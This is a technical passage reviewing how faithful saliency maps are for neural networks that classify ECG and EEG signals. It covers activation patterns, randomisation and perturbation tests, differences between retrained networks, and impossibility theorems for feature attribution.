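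In a coloured path through the heart, the locations come from CineECG. The network only supplies a score for each moment, and the same score applies to all three spatial coordinates. If the path is highlighted near the septum, the wall between the ventricles, that moment mattered to the network's output and CineECG places the impulse there at that moment. The highlighting doesn't show that the network has learned where in the heart the fault lies.

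## EEG and other signals recorded from the body

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity, typically through 19 to 128 electrodes on the scalp. Doctors use it to diagnose epilepsy, and engineers use it to let paralysed people control devices. An ECG repeats the same waves in the same order, so a reader can at least name the wave that a saliency map highlights. Most EEG recordings have no such sequence, so readers look at the strength of rhythms and where on the head they appear. They may therefore mistake a saliency map of an EEG for a map of the brain, in which a bright electrode marks the tissue that matters.

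### What one electrode records

Electrical activity in the brain spreads through brain tissue, skull and skin before it reaches the electrodes. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain that at the frequencies of interest this spread is practically instantaneous and that contributions from different areas simply add up. The voltages $x$ at the electrodes are therefore

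$$x = Ls + \varepsilon$$

where $s$ is the activity at thousands of places in the brain, $L$ is a table of how strongly each place affects each electrode, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Every electrode records a weighted sum of many sources, and every source reaches many electrodes. ECG leads mix their sources too, but the heartbeat activates the parts of the heart in a known order. Brain sources can be active at the same time and independently of one another.

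The recording also depends on the reference electrode, against which the machine measures all the other electrodes. (This is unrelated to the reference input of a saliency method.) Some laboratories put it on the nose, and others subtract the average of all electrodes. Changing the reference subtracts the same voltage from every channel.

Suppose three electrodes measure 12, 7 and 2 microvolts against the nose, and a model's score is channel 1 minus channel 2. The average of the three is 7.

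| Reference | Voltages | Score | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | 12, 7, 2 | 5 | 12, −7, 0 |
| Average of the three | 5, 0, −5 | 5 | 5, 0, 0 |

The brain activity, the model and the prediction are the same in both rows, but channel 2 goes from strong evidence against to no evidence. The plain gradient is 1, −1 and 0 in both rows. However, the gradient is not unique with an average reference. The channels then always add up to zero, an exact redundancy like the one among the limb leads, so adding the same constant to every channel's gradient does not change any prediction.

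### Full weight for a channel without the signal

Haufe and colleagues showed that even a perfect model's weights need not indicate where the signal is. In their simplest example, channel 1 records the signal of interest $s$ plus a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the disturbance:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The best possible score is $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $s$ exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the channel without the signal has a weight of the same size as the channel with the signal. The next table shows gradient times input for a signal of 1 and two values of the disturbance.

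| Disturbance | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Score | Relevance of channel 1 | Relevance of channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 3 |

In the second row, all the positive relevance is in channel 2, which doesn't contain the signal. Integrated Gradients and occlusion with a flat line give the same values. The maps are faithful because the model needs channel 2, but it would be wrong to conclude that the signal is there. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who drew that conclusion might cut in the wrong place.

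A channel without the signal can even receive the larger weight. In their second example, the two classes differ by 3 units in channel 1 and not at all in channel 2, but the noise in the two channels tends to move in opposite directions. Adding channel 2 therefore cancels some of the noise in channel 1. Because the noise in channel 2 is smaller, the best linear classifier gives it twice the weight of channel 1. The correlation with the correct class is 0.83 for channel 1 alone, 0.04 for channel 2 alone and 0.92 for the combination.

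The same reasoning applies to an ECG. Breathing and poor electrode contact make the whole trace drift, so a network that measures ST elevation properly has to subtract the level of the isoelectric line. A faithful map would highlight this flat stretch of the trace, even though it is no different in patients with ischaemia. A cardiologist might dismiss this highlighting as an error, although cardiologists make the same subtraction when they measure the ST segment by eye.

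Wearable devices raise a similar problem when they record arm movement alongside the pulse. A network can use the motion sensor to remove movement from the pulse signal, or to estimate heart rate from how hard the person is exercising. A saliency map would assign the motion sensor high relevance in both cases, but only the network that removes movement would still work for someone whose heart is racing while they sit still.

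### From weights to patterns

For linear models, Haufe and colleagues offer a correction. It replaces each channel's weight with a measure of how the channel varies together with the model's output $\hat{s}$:

$$a_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, \hat{s})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

The values $a_i$ form an activation pattern. In the two-channel example, $\hat{s}$ equals $s$. If the disturbance is independent of the signal, channel 2 does not vary with $\hat{s}$, so the pattern is 1 for channel 1 and 0 for channel 2.

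They tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which the signal made up 10 per cent of the recording, a disturbance 60 per cent and noise 30 per cent. The weights of three versions of logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, correlated with the true location of the signal at 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76. The corresponding patterns correlated at 0.96 to 0.99. All three sets of weights were large in one corner that contained the disturbance but no signal. Those weights varied little between datasets, so repeating the experiment would not have exposed the mistake.

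Unlike saliency maps, activation patterns describe where the signal is in the data. For ordinary least-squares models, Haufe and colleagues prove that the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each channel and the correct label, which can be calculated without a model. Predicting what happens if electrode 2 comes loose requires the weights instead. With a disturbance of 3, losing channel 2 would raise the score from 1 to 4.

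*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extended the correction to non-linear models. Its method, PatternLocal, first approximates the network near one recording with a linear model, using LIME, KernelSHAP or the gradient. It then calculates how each input varies with that linear model's output across similar training examples.

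Their example has two signals and three channels:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

The label depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign, so the best score is $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. Its gradient with respect to $x_3$ is $s_1 - s_2$. If $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = -1$, the gradients for the three channels are −1, 1 and 2, so the third channel, which contains only noise, has the largest gradient. Across 2,500 simulated cases, LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient all gave this channel substantial relevance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

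Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images and on brain scans with artificial lesions, not on EEG. PatternLocal usually did better than the other saliency methods, but when the shapes in the images moved and rotated against smooth noise, simple edge detectors did as well or better. The method assumes that the same input means roughly the same thing in every example. This assumption is reasonable for brain scans in a standard position, but not for EEG or ECG windows that start at arbitrary moments.

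### Simulated EEG with a known answer

Nobody knows exactly which activity in a real EEG a network ought to use, so some researchers simulate the recordings. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, placed artificial signals in a computer model of the head and calculated the voltages at 62 electrodes. They trained convolutional networks on three tasks, using one-second recordings:

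- The timing task had four kinds of brief deflection, which differed in timing, direction or source.
- The frequency task had bursts of rhythm in four frequency bands.
- The location task had signals from the left or right half of the brain.

They also varied the amount of noise. From the least noise to the most, accuracy fell from 99.5 to 73.7 per cent for timing, from 98.0 to 42.0 per cent for frequency and from 99.0 to 71.7 per cent for location. Guessing would give 25 per cent for timing and frequency and 50 per cent for location.

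Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal scored twelve saliency methods on timing and frequency by the share of relevance that fell where the signal was. DeepLIFT did best on both, closely followed by LRP and gradient times input. Grad-CAM did poorly on timing because its coarse map has to be stretched over the recording, but it was among the best at location when the noise was moderate. The plain gradient also often found the signal, but its maps changed little when random numbers replaced the network's weights. The researchers recommend DeepLIFT or LRP for general use.

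The frequency result is weaker than it appears because each burst lasted 400 to 600 milliseconds of a one-second recording, so a random map would have placed about half its relevance in the right period. A high score also shows only that the relevance fell mostly within the burst, not which frequency the network used.

The location test has the problem that Haufe and colleagues identified. It compared each map with the way the signal spreads over the scalp, which is an activation pattern. The simulated noise came from sources in the brain and reached many electrodes at once, so a good network could reduce it by subtracting one electrode's signal from another's. A faithful map of that network would highlight the electrodes used to cancel noise, and would score lower as a result. Grad-CAM may have scored well partly because its maps are smooth, as activation patterns usually are.

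The recommendation may not hold for other signals either. DeepLIFT used a flat line as its reference input, so it favours large voltages, as do LRP and gradient times input. This preference is useful for finding deflections and bursts. *Explainable Deep Learning for Medical Time Series Data* (Frick, Glüge and colleagues, 2021) found that LRP, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Grad-CAM++ all failed on artificial signals in which the decisive stretch was zero.

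More recent studies test large networks that researchers first train on thousands of hours of EEG and then adapt to a task. *EEG-Xplain* (September 2026) compared saliency methods on several of these networks. Faithfulness was generally low along the time axis and better across channels. No method was best for every combination of network and task, so a network architecture or task different from those in the 2023 study may need a different saliency method.

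### From electrodes to brain regions

Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman (2026), in *EEG-PRISM*, argue that scores for single electrodes mislead because neighbouring electrodes are strongly correlated. Their method transfers the relevance to frequencies or to places in the brain. If the recording is $x = Wz$, where $z$ holds the new coordinates, the relevance of coordinate $i$ is

$$\phi_i^z = z_i \sum_j W_{ji}\,\frac{\phi_j^x}{x_j}$$

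Dividing an electrode's relevance by its voltage gives its relevance per microvolt. To get the relevance of a source, we add up these values across electrodes, weighting each by how strongly the source contributes to that electrode, and multiply the total by the source's activity.

The recording determines $z$ exactly when $z$ describes frequencies, but not when it describes places in the brain, because a few dozen electrodes cannot determine the activity of thousands of sources. Many patterns of brain activity would produce the same recording, so the software has to make further assumptions to choose one. Any error in that choice carries over into the map.

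Shama and colleagues tested this on 400 simulated recordings from 32 electrodes, with five networks and up to four saliency methods per network. Each recording contained a rhythm from a random place in the brain, and the networks' task was to identify its frequency band. The maps highlighted the correct band in 94 to 100 per cent of cases and the correct one of five brain regions in 60 to 69 per cent, with an average location error of about 3 centimetres.

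The source's location did not affect the correct answer, so the second figure does not show that the networks had learned anything about location. The formula multiplies by source activity, which favours the strongest source. A map of estimated brain activity, made without any network, might have done about as well.

They then applied the method to recordings from 124 people with epilepsy, using networks that detected seizures with about 88 per cent accuracy. About half the time, the region with the most relevance was where doctors had located the start of the seizure. Always answering "right posterior", the most common region, would have been correct for 45 of the 124 patients, or 36 per cent. The maps therefore contain some information about where seizures start, but far too little to guide surgery.

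### Moving the recording window

Wearable devices record continuously, and software cuts the recording into windows that can begin at any point in a heartbeat. When Integrated Gradients uses a real heartbeat as its reference input, as in the study of exercise by Getnet and colleagues, the same beat can get a different saliency map depending on where the window begins.

Suppose a model adds up all the voltages in a window containing one beat, and each beat is a single peak, 1.2 millivolts high during exercise and 1.0 in the resting reference. The gradient is 1 everywhere, so each sample's relevance is the exercise voltage minus the resting voltage. If the peaks coincide, the exercise peak gets a relevance of 0.2. If the exercise window starts 100 milliseconds later, the exercise peak lines up with a flat part of the reference and gets 1.2. The position of the resting peak gets −1.0, although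 the exercise trace is flat there. The relevances still add up to 0.2, and the prediction has not changed. With a flat reference, the exercise peak would get 1.2 in both windows.

Getnet and colleagues avoid this by sliding the resting trace into line with the exercise trace. For a resting heartbeat of $P$ samples, the shift they choose is

$$p^* = \arg\max_{0 \le p < P}\left|\sum_k t_k\, b_{(k+p) \bmod P}\right|$$

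Here $t$ is the exercise trace and $b$ the resting trace. When the window moves by 100 milliseconds, the best shift changes by the same amount, so the difference between the traces stays aligned with the heartbeat. The paper illustrates the problem with two windows of running compared with the same resting trace, but does not measure how much more consistent the maps become after alignment.

The correction makes the reference input independent of the window's position, but their network still depends on it. The first layer moves its filters two samples at a time, so starting the window one sample later changes which samples each filter covers. The gradients can therefore change even when the reference is perfectly aligned.

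To compare maps from different windows, they also divided the time between successive R peaks into four equal parts and added up the relevance in each. They took the second part to represent the T wave and the third to represent the P wave, and these two scored highest. But which part contains a wave depends on the heart rate. The P wave typically runs from about 200 to 120 milliseconds before the R peak. At 100 beats per minute, each part lasts 150 milliseconds and most of the P wave falls in the third. At 60 beats per minute, each part lasts 250 milliseconds and the whole P wave falls in the fourth. High relevance in the third part is therefore better evidence that the P wave was relevant during running than during standing.

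An EEG is harder to align because it usually has no regular beat. The alpha rhythm, which is strong when people relax with their eyes closed, repeats about ten times a second. If the resting reference contains an equally strong rhythm and the two are aligned, their difference is close to zero. Shifting one by 50 milliseconds places its peaks over the other's troughs, and the difference then reaches twice the amplitude of either. The rhythm also speeds up and slows down, so no single shift can align a long window. Scoring frequencies instead of time points largely avoids the problem, since moving a steady rhythm in time does not change its strength, but the map then no longer shows when the rhythm occurred.

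## Whether maps depend on the trained model and survive retraining

A saliency map is supposed to explain one particular trained network. To test whether it does, researchers can replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and check whether the map changes. They can also retrain the network from a different random start and check whether the map stays roughly the same, or alter the samples with the highest scores and check whether the prediction gets worse. Unlike comparisons with guideline regions, these tests do not require an expert to decide what the map should highlight.

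### Replacing the learned weights

The randomisation test comes from image recognition, where Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied it to several popular saliency methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed a map for a trained network, replaced the weights of the last layer with random numbers, then computed the map again and compared it with the original. They repeated this as they randomised the earlier layers one by one, working back towards the input until no learned weights remained.

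A saliency map that hardly changes when the network's trained weights are replaced with random ones cannot explain what the network learned. On photographs, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed this test, while the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. The maps from the two failing methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained model.

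In *X-Beat*, Grad-CAM maps from the trained ECG network had an average correlation of −0.038 with maps from an untrained network of the same design. This near-zero correlation shows only that the maps depend on the weights. It would probably have been similar if the network had learned to read the page layout instead of the heartbeat.

The outcome can also depend on whether the maps show absolute values. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers, the signed correlation for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients fell to zero almost at once, but the absolute maps still looked much like the originals. A simple ECG shows why. Suppose a tenth of the samples are at 1 millivolt and the rest at zero, and two networks have completely unrelated gradients, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The signed gradient-times-input maps then have an expected correlation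 of zero. For the absolute maps it is

$$r = \frac{\tfrac{2}{\pi}\,\mathrm{Var}(|x|)}{\mathrm{E}(x^2) - \tfrac{2}{\pi}\,(\mathrm{E}|x|)^2} = \frac{0.637 \times 0.09}{0.1 - 0.0064} \approx 0.61$$

The two maps agree because both multiply by the same heartbeat.

Saliency maps can be correct even when they look similar for trained and untrained networks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so both networks may respond to it. When they trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of the digit was missing, its Guided Backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of an untrained network. An ECG cut to a single aligned heartbeat resembles the centred digit because it contains a few waves on a nearly flat line.

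### Altering the highlighted samples

A perturbation test ranks the samples of a recording by relevance and replaces them step by step, starting with the highest. If the map is faithful, the prediction should deteriorate quickly. A second run starts with the lowest-scoring samples and should do little damage at first. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, use the average gap between the two runs, called the degradation score:

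$$DS = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(q_i^{\text{lowest first}} - q_i^{\text{highest first}}\right)$$

Here $q_i$ is the predicted probability of the class after $i$ steps, and $m$ is the number of steps. A positive score means that the highly ranked samples mattered more to the prediction, at least when replaced in this way. A score near zero may mean that the map is wrong or that the replacement values were a poor choice.

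Baer and colleagues found that the scores differed between classes on four public collections of time series. They suspect that a network can associate the replacement value with one of the classes. On an ECG, for example, flattening the QRS complex could strengthen a prediction of low QRS voltage even if the map is accurate. Averaging the scores across classes hides this problem. If the score is 1 for one class and 0 for the other, the mean is 0.5, so Baer and colleagues subtract half the difference between the classes, which lowers it to 0. In experiments on artificial signals, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) found that perturbation tests often gave the better score to one class when comparison with the known answer gave it to the other.

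The result of an erasure test also depends on how much is erased. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) tested networks that estimate the heart's pumping strength from 32-frame ultrasound clips. Erasing the ventricle from the two frames that experts had traced changed the estimate no more than erasing a control region (0.0173 against 0.0182). Erasing it from every frame showed that the network did use it. The same problem arises with a ten-second ECG, because the network can still use the other P waves after one is erased.

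Some researchers erase the highlighted samples from the training recordings as well and train a new network on what is left, so that it is used to recordings with gaps. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) shows that the position of the gaps can reveal the correct class. If the maps mark the QRS complex in bundle branch block and the PR interval in atrioventricular block, the new network can tell the two apart by where the gap is. Its accuracy then stays high, and a good saliency method gets a bad score. Rong and colleagues make the gaps harder to detect by filling them with values interpolated from neighbouring samples plus a little noise. In their image experiments, this also made retraining unnecessary, which reduced computation by up to 99 per cent.

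### Twelve methods and 90 networks

Arends and colleagues ran all these tests on ECGs from the University Medical Center Utrecht. They used 873,710 recordings from 192,257 patients and reduced each recording to a median beat, a single representative heartbeat that software builds by aligning all the beats in the recording. For each of nine diagnoses, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 90 in total. The mean area under the curve (AUROC) was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. They then used 12 saliency methods to produce more than 1.5 million maps.

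The first comparison applied different saliency methods to the same network and the same ECG. Methods with similar formulas tended to agree. GradientSHAP and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients had a correlation of 0.96, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM had a correlation of only 0.37, even though Guided Grad-CAM is computed by multiplying the Guided Backpropagation map by another map. Correlations between families of methods were all low. Arends and colleagues do not consider the low correlations a flaw in the methods, because different formulas measure different things.

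To test whether maps survive retraining, researchers compared maps of the same ECG from networks trained from different random starts. Most methods had mean correlations between 0.41 and 0.65. Guided Grad-CAM had the lowest, at 0.29, and SmoothGrad the highest, at 0.82. Correlations varied less by diagnosis than by method. Averaged over all methods, they ranged from 0.54 for low QRS voltage and for left ventricular hypertrophy (a thickened left ventricle) to 0.62 for first-degree atrioventricular block.

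The randomisation test covered only one network, which detected atrial fibrillation. The correlation with the original map fell for all 12 methods within the first three steps, as did the network's accuracy. For most methods, the correlation ended near zero. For the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation, it declined more slowly and never reached zero, even after every layer had random weights. This differs from the results on photographs, where the plain gradient passed and Guided Grad-CAM failed.

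For the perturbation test, they replaced the highest-scoring 1 per cent of samples, ran the network again, and repeated this until they had altered 30 per cent of the input. The AUROC fell to about 0.50, which is chance level, when they replaced the samples chosen by SmoothGrad. It fell to about 0.65 with the plain gradient, gradient times input and DeepLiftSHAP, and to about 0.75 with most other methods. With Grad-CAM it was still 0.92, which suggests that the networks' performance did not depend on most of what Grad-CAM highlighted.

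The main article gives no result for replacing 30 per cent of the samples at random, so it is hard to tell how much of each fall came from the choice of samples. It also describes the replacement values as having noise introduced with a standard deviation of 0.25 in the methods section, but as interpolated values multiplied by noise in a figure caption. Multiplying by noise would leave the isoelectric line almost flat, whereas adding noise would disturb it.

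The use of median beats also limits the conclusions, because a single beat doesn't show the heart rate or an irregular rhythm. The networks had to recognise atrial fibrillation and a slow or fast pulse from the waves alone.

### SmoothGrad's conflicting results

SmoothGrad was the most consistent method after retraining and identified the most damaging samples, but part of its map remained even after everything the network had learned was erased. Its smoothing may explain both the consistency and the part of the map that remained.

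Suppose every map is the sum of three independent parts. The first, with variance 1, reflects the heartbeat and the network's design, so it appears even with random weights. The second, with variance 3, depends on the weights and is the same in all retrained networks. The third, with variance 4, is noise that differs between networks. Two retrained networks then share 4 of the 8 units of variance, so their maps have a correlation of 0.5. A trained and a randomised network share 1 unit, so their maps have a correlation of 0.125 if the randomised map has the same total variance. Now suppose smoothing reduces the noise variance from 4 to 1.

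| Comparison | Before smoothing | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and retrained network | 4/8 = 0.50 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Trained and randomised network | 1/8 = 0.13 | 1/5 = 0.20 |

Smoothing a map improves its result on the retraining test and worsens its result on the randomisation test, even though it leaves the part of the map that reflects learning unchanged.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a similar conflict on photographs, where Guided Backpropagation did badly on the randomisation test but beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on a perturbation test. They prove that pure noise gets nearly the best possible score on the standard randomisation test, so the test favours noisier methods. They also show that strong signals tend to stay dominant when the weights are random.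 If one group of signals inside the network is at least three times as strong as another group of equal size, and the stronger group raises the output, the weaker group outweighs it at most about one time in ten. A tall QRS complex may therefore still dominate a network with random weights, and a faithful map should show this.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test only to establish whether the weights affect the map, not to rank methods that pass. SmoothGrad passes by that standard because its correlation fell. Arends and colleagues are right that its maps do not depend entirely on the learned weights, but this is a less serious fault than it first appears.

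The software may have contributed. Arends and colleagues used Captum, which by default returns absolute values for the plain gradient. If they kept this default, the maps for the plain gradient, and perhaps for SmoothGrad, had no negative scores that could cancel the shared pattern. This would not explain the result for Guided Backpropagation, which also failed on photographs.

SmoothGrad's success in the perturbation test deserves some caution too. Let $g_i$ be the gradient at sample $i$. If the test adds small independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to a set $S$ of samples, the variance of the resulting change in the score is approximately

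$$\sigma^2 \sum_{i \in S} g_i^2$$

Small noise changes the model's output most when it is added to the samples with the largest gradients, and the plain gradient ranks samples by the size of their gradients. SmoothGrad averages gradients over many noisy copies of the recording, so it should predict the effect of larger noise even better. A test that partly consists of adding noise therefore favours these two methods. It is less suited to Integrated Gradients, which measures the difference from a reference input.

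A useful control would be to repeat the perturbation test with SmoothGrad maps from a randomised network. If altering the samples those maps highlight reduced performance almost as much, SmoothGrad's good result would reflect the shape of the heartbeat more than what the network had learned.

### Equally accurate networks can differ

Arends and colleagues judge the retraining results by implementation invariance, the principle that two networks that compute the same function should receive the same map. They argue that the maps varied considerably even though the networks were all accurate. But the principle applies only to networks that give the same output for every possible input. Two networks with the same AUROC can make mistakes on different patients, or reach the same diagnosis from different signs. If one recognises left bundle branch block by the width of the QRS complex and another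 by the missing Q wave in V5 and V6, faithful maps of the two ought to differ.

Even identical diagnoses for every patient would not be enough. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove that two models can assign the same labels everywhere and still have completely different gradients almost everywhere. A small example uses the level of the ST segment and the height $R$ of the R peak, both in millivolts, and diagnoses ischaemia when the score is positive:

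$$f_1 = ST - 0.1, \qquad f_2 = \begin{cases} R + 10 & \text{if } ST > 0.1\\ R - 10 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When the R peak is between 0 and 10 millivolts, the two models give every patient the same diagnosis. But the gradient of $f_1$ marks only the ST segment, and the gradient of $f_2$ marks only the R peak (except exactly at the threshold). Both gradients are correct, but the second describes how the score varies among patients with the same diagnosis, which is of little use to a doctor who wants to know why the model chose that diagnosis.

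Black and colleagues also found that models of similar accuracy, trained on a public credit risk dataset, agreed on fewer than two of the five most important features on average.

All 12 methods in the Utrecht results explained the same 90 networks, so the gap in consistency between Guided Grad-CAM (0.29) and SmoothGrad (0.82) must come from the methods. Higher consistency does not make SmoothGrad more faithful, because a method that coloured the QRS complex in every ECG, whatever the network, would be almost perfectly consistent.

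Researchers could separate the two causes by, for example, flattening the P wave in the same ECGs and comparing how much each of the ten networks' predictions changed. If the changes were nearly equal but the maps disagreed about the P wave, the method would be the more likely cause. If the changes differed, the networks would be using the P wave to different degrees. Arends and colleagues report correlations between the maps but no comparison of this kind, so their results do not show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods.

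For a researcher who hopes to discover a new sign of disease, a region that one network's map highlights and another's does not is weak evidence about the heart, whatever the cause of the disagreement. Combining several networks doubled the agreement between maps on average in the experiments by Black and colleagues. But the combined map explains the group of networks, so a hospital that runs only one of them would still need a map for that one. Summary measures may also be more stable than single maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compared how image networks rank regions across many pictures, and these comparisons remained stable when the networks were retrained.

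### Maps that beat random removal

Fatima, Abadian and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*. Their network sorts single heartbeats into five types with 98.51 per cent accuracy, and they explained it with Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. Removing the 20 per cent of samples with the highest scores reduced the network's confidence by 42.6 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for random removal. Inserting only the top 30 per cent restored 91.3 per cent of its original confidence. Randomising the weights reduced the rank correlation with the original map to 0.18.

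The random control is a strength, and the large difference shows that the maps contain some information about which samples matter. However, the control may have been too easy to beat. Each heartbeat had 187 samples at 360 per second, so 20 per cent is 37 samples, or about 103 milliseconds. This is roughly the length of a QRS complex, which received 61.4 per cent of the relevance. Removing the top samples therefore probably removed much of the complex, while random removal would scatter gaps over the whole beat and leave its overall shape intact. A map that copied the voltage might also have beaten random removal. Removing a continuous stretch of the same length from elsewhere in the beat would have been a harder test.

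Fatima and colleagues do not say what they replaced the removed samples with, or whether the figures are for Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients. Those two methods had quite different results in the Utrecht experiment, where the final AUROC was 0.92 for Grad-CAM and about 0.75 for most of the other methods.

The maps also omit four measurements of the time between beats, which the network received along with the trace and which help to identify premature beats. All of the reported relevance is divided among the P wave, the QRS complex, the T wave and the rest of the trace. The window also ends 261 milliseconds after the R peak, before a typical T wave has finished, so the T wave's share of 14.2 per cent may be too low. Fatima and colleagues present these shares as matching the way cardiologists read an ECG, but the shares depend partly on the omission of the timing measurements and on where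 the window ends.

### The same heartbeat in colour

Hutchinson and colleagues tested whether maps stay stable when the image changes slightly, rather than when the network is retrained. They recomputed each map after a small change to the image and measured how similar the two maps were, with 1 meaning identical in pattern. They compared the results for plain ECG images and images with colour under the QT interval. At the first visit, colour raised the median similarity from 0.80 to 0.985 for Guided Backpropagation and from 0.53 to 0.70 for the plain gradient. Occlusion and Grad-CAM were already above 0.99 without colour. Layer-wise relevance propagation stayed near zero with or without colour.

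With colour, the share of relevance in the QT region rose from 0.70 to 0.81 for the plain gradient and from 0.69 to 0.80 for Integrated Gradients.

A saliency map can be stable and still give practically no information about what affected the prediction. Grad-CAM's maps barely changed when the image did, but its median score on a perturbation test was 0.003 with colour and 0.000 without.

The other maps were no more faithful with colour when Hutchinson and colleagues compared only the 20 beats that both networks had classified correctly, and for three methods they were less faithful. The gains in localisation and stability persisted for six of the seven methods compared. Colour had appeared to improve faithfulness in the first comparison, where the median perturbation score for occlusion was 0.82 with colour and −0.63 without. But the colour network had detected 85 of the 125 at-risk heartbeats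 and the plain one only 23, and a perturbation test has little to measure when the network assigns a low risk from the start. The colour network's scores also rose and fell almost exactly with its predicted risk (rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96).

They attribute those gains to the colour alone, because the two networks had the same design, training data and random seed. But they trained a separate network for each drawing, and the images differed from the first training step, so the weights developed differently despite the shared seed. The Utrecht results show that maps can change considerably between networks even when the input format stays the same.

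The gains at the second visit were nearly identical, but they came from the same two networks, so any chance effect of training would have appeared at both visits. Training ten networks for each drawing would show whether the effect of colour is larger than the ordinary variation between networks.

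## Testing maps against a known answer

Ragonesi and colleagues wrote that no formal mathematical framework exists for checking whether a highlighted feature has physiological meaning. So they validated their own maps with standard sanity checks and a review by a co-author, a cardiologist who specialises in Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome.

The physiological meaning of a saliency map depends on three links: from the map to the model, from the model to the signal, and from the signal to the heart. An example from Wagner and colleagues shows how each can fail. They trained two networks to recognise left ventricular hypertrophy, and the maps for both gave the highest relevance to the R peak in lead V5. The link from map to model holds if that peak affects the network's score. The link from model to signal holds if we have correctly identified what the network measures there, which could be the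 peak's height or its shape. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that their maps do not settle this. The link from signal to heart holds if the peak is tall because the left ventricle is thickened, but in a thin young person it may be tall because the electrode is close to the heart. The usual voltage rule for hypertrophy is that the R wave in V5 and the S wave in V1 total more than 3.5 millivolts, but a sizeable number of normal recordings also meet it.

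### What the axioms prove

Researchers often justify a saliency method by its axioms, the mathematical properties that it always satisfies. These axioms relate the map only to the model, not to the heart. Completeness, for example, only requires the relevances to add up to the difference between two of the network's scores. Integrated Gradients would satisfy completeness even if the network had memorised a training set with shuffled diagnoses.

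Completeness does not guarantee a faithful map either. A method would satisfy it even if it always assigned the whole difference between the model's outputs for the recording and the baseline to the recording's first sample.

Even a combination of reasonable axioms can fail to answer simple questions about a network, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a slightly higher ST segment would raise a network's score for ischaemia. The patient's ST level $v$ is 0.2 millivolts, the reference input is a flat line, and there are two possible models:

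$$f_1 = 5v, \qquad f_2 = \begin{cases} 15v & \text{if } v \le 0.1\\ 2 - 5v & \text{if } v > 0.1\end{cases}$$

| Model | Score at 0 mV | Score at 0.2 mV | Relevance of the ST segment | Score at 0.25 mV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| $f_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give the ST segment a relevance of 1 in both models, because completeness requires it. But a higher ST segment raises the score of $f_1$ and lowers that of $f_2$. Since the maps are identical, any rule for reading them must predict a rise in the score with the same probability $p$ for both models. The rule is then right about $f_1$ with probability $p$ and about $f_2$ with probability $1 - p$, so its average accuracy is 1/2, the same as random guessing.

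The theorem extends this to recordings with many samples. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability of answering "yes" for any network where "yes" is correct, and specificity the lowest probability of answering "no" for any network where "no" is correct. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

for every rule that uses only the map. The result requires a method that is complete and also linear, which roughly means that it explains a sum of separate functions by explaining each one separately. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the family of Shapley-value methods, qualify. The question must concern the network's behaviour near the recording, and the reference input must lie outside that neighbourhood. The class of models must also be rich enough for a model's behaviour near the recording to leave its behaviour elsewhere open, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

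This worst-case result shows that such maps can be useless for the doctor's question, but not that they are useless for every trained ECG network. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. In the example, the gradient is +5 for $f_1$ and −5 for $f_2$, so it gives the right answer for small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. Here, that means raising the ST segment to 0.25 millivolts and reading the new score.

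Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) later proved, in *The Attribution Impossibility*, that if some features are collinear, meaning that one closely follows another, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete (free of ties). The order of a collinear pair is effectively random. As a remedy, they propose averaging the Shapley values of several models. Neighbouring samples of an ECG are close to collinear, so their exact ranking within a wave deserves little weight.

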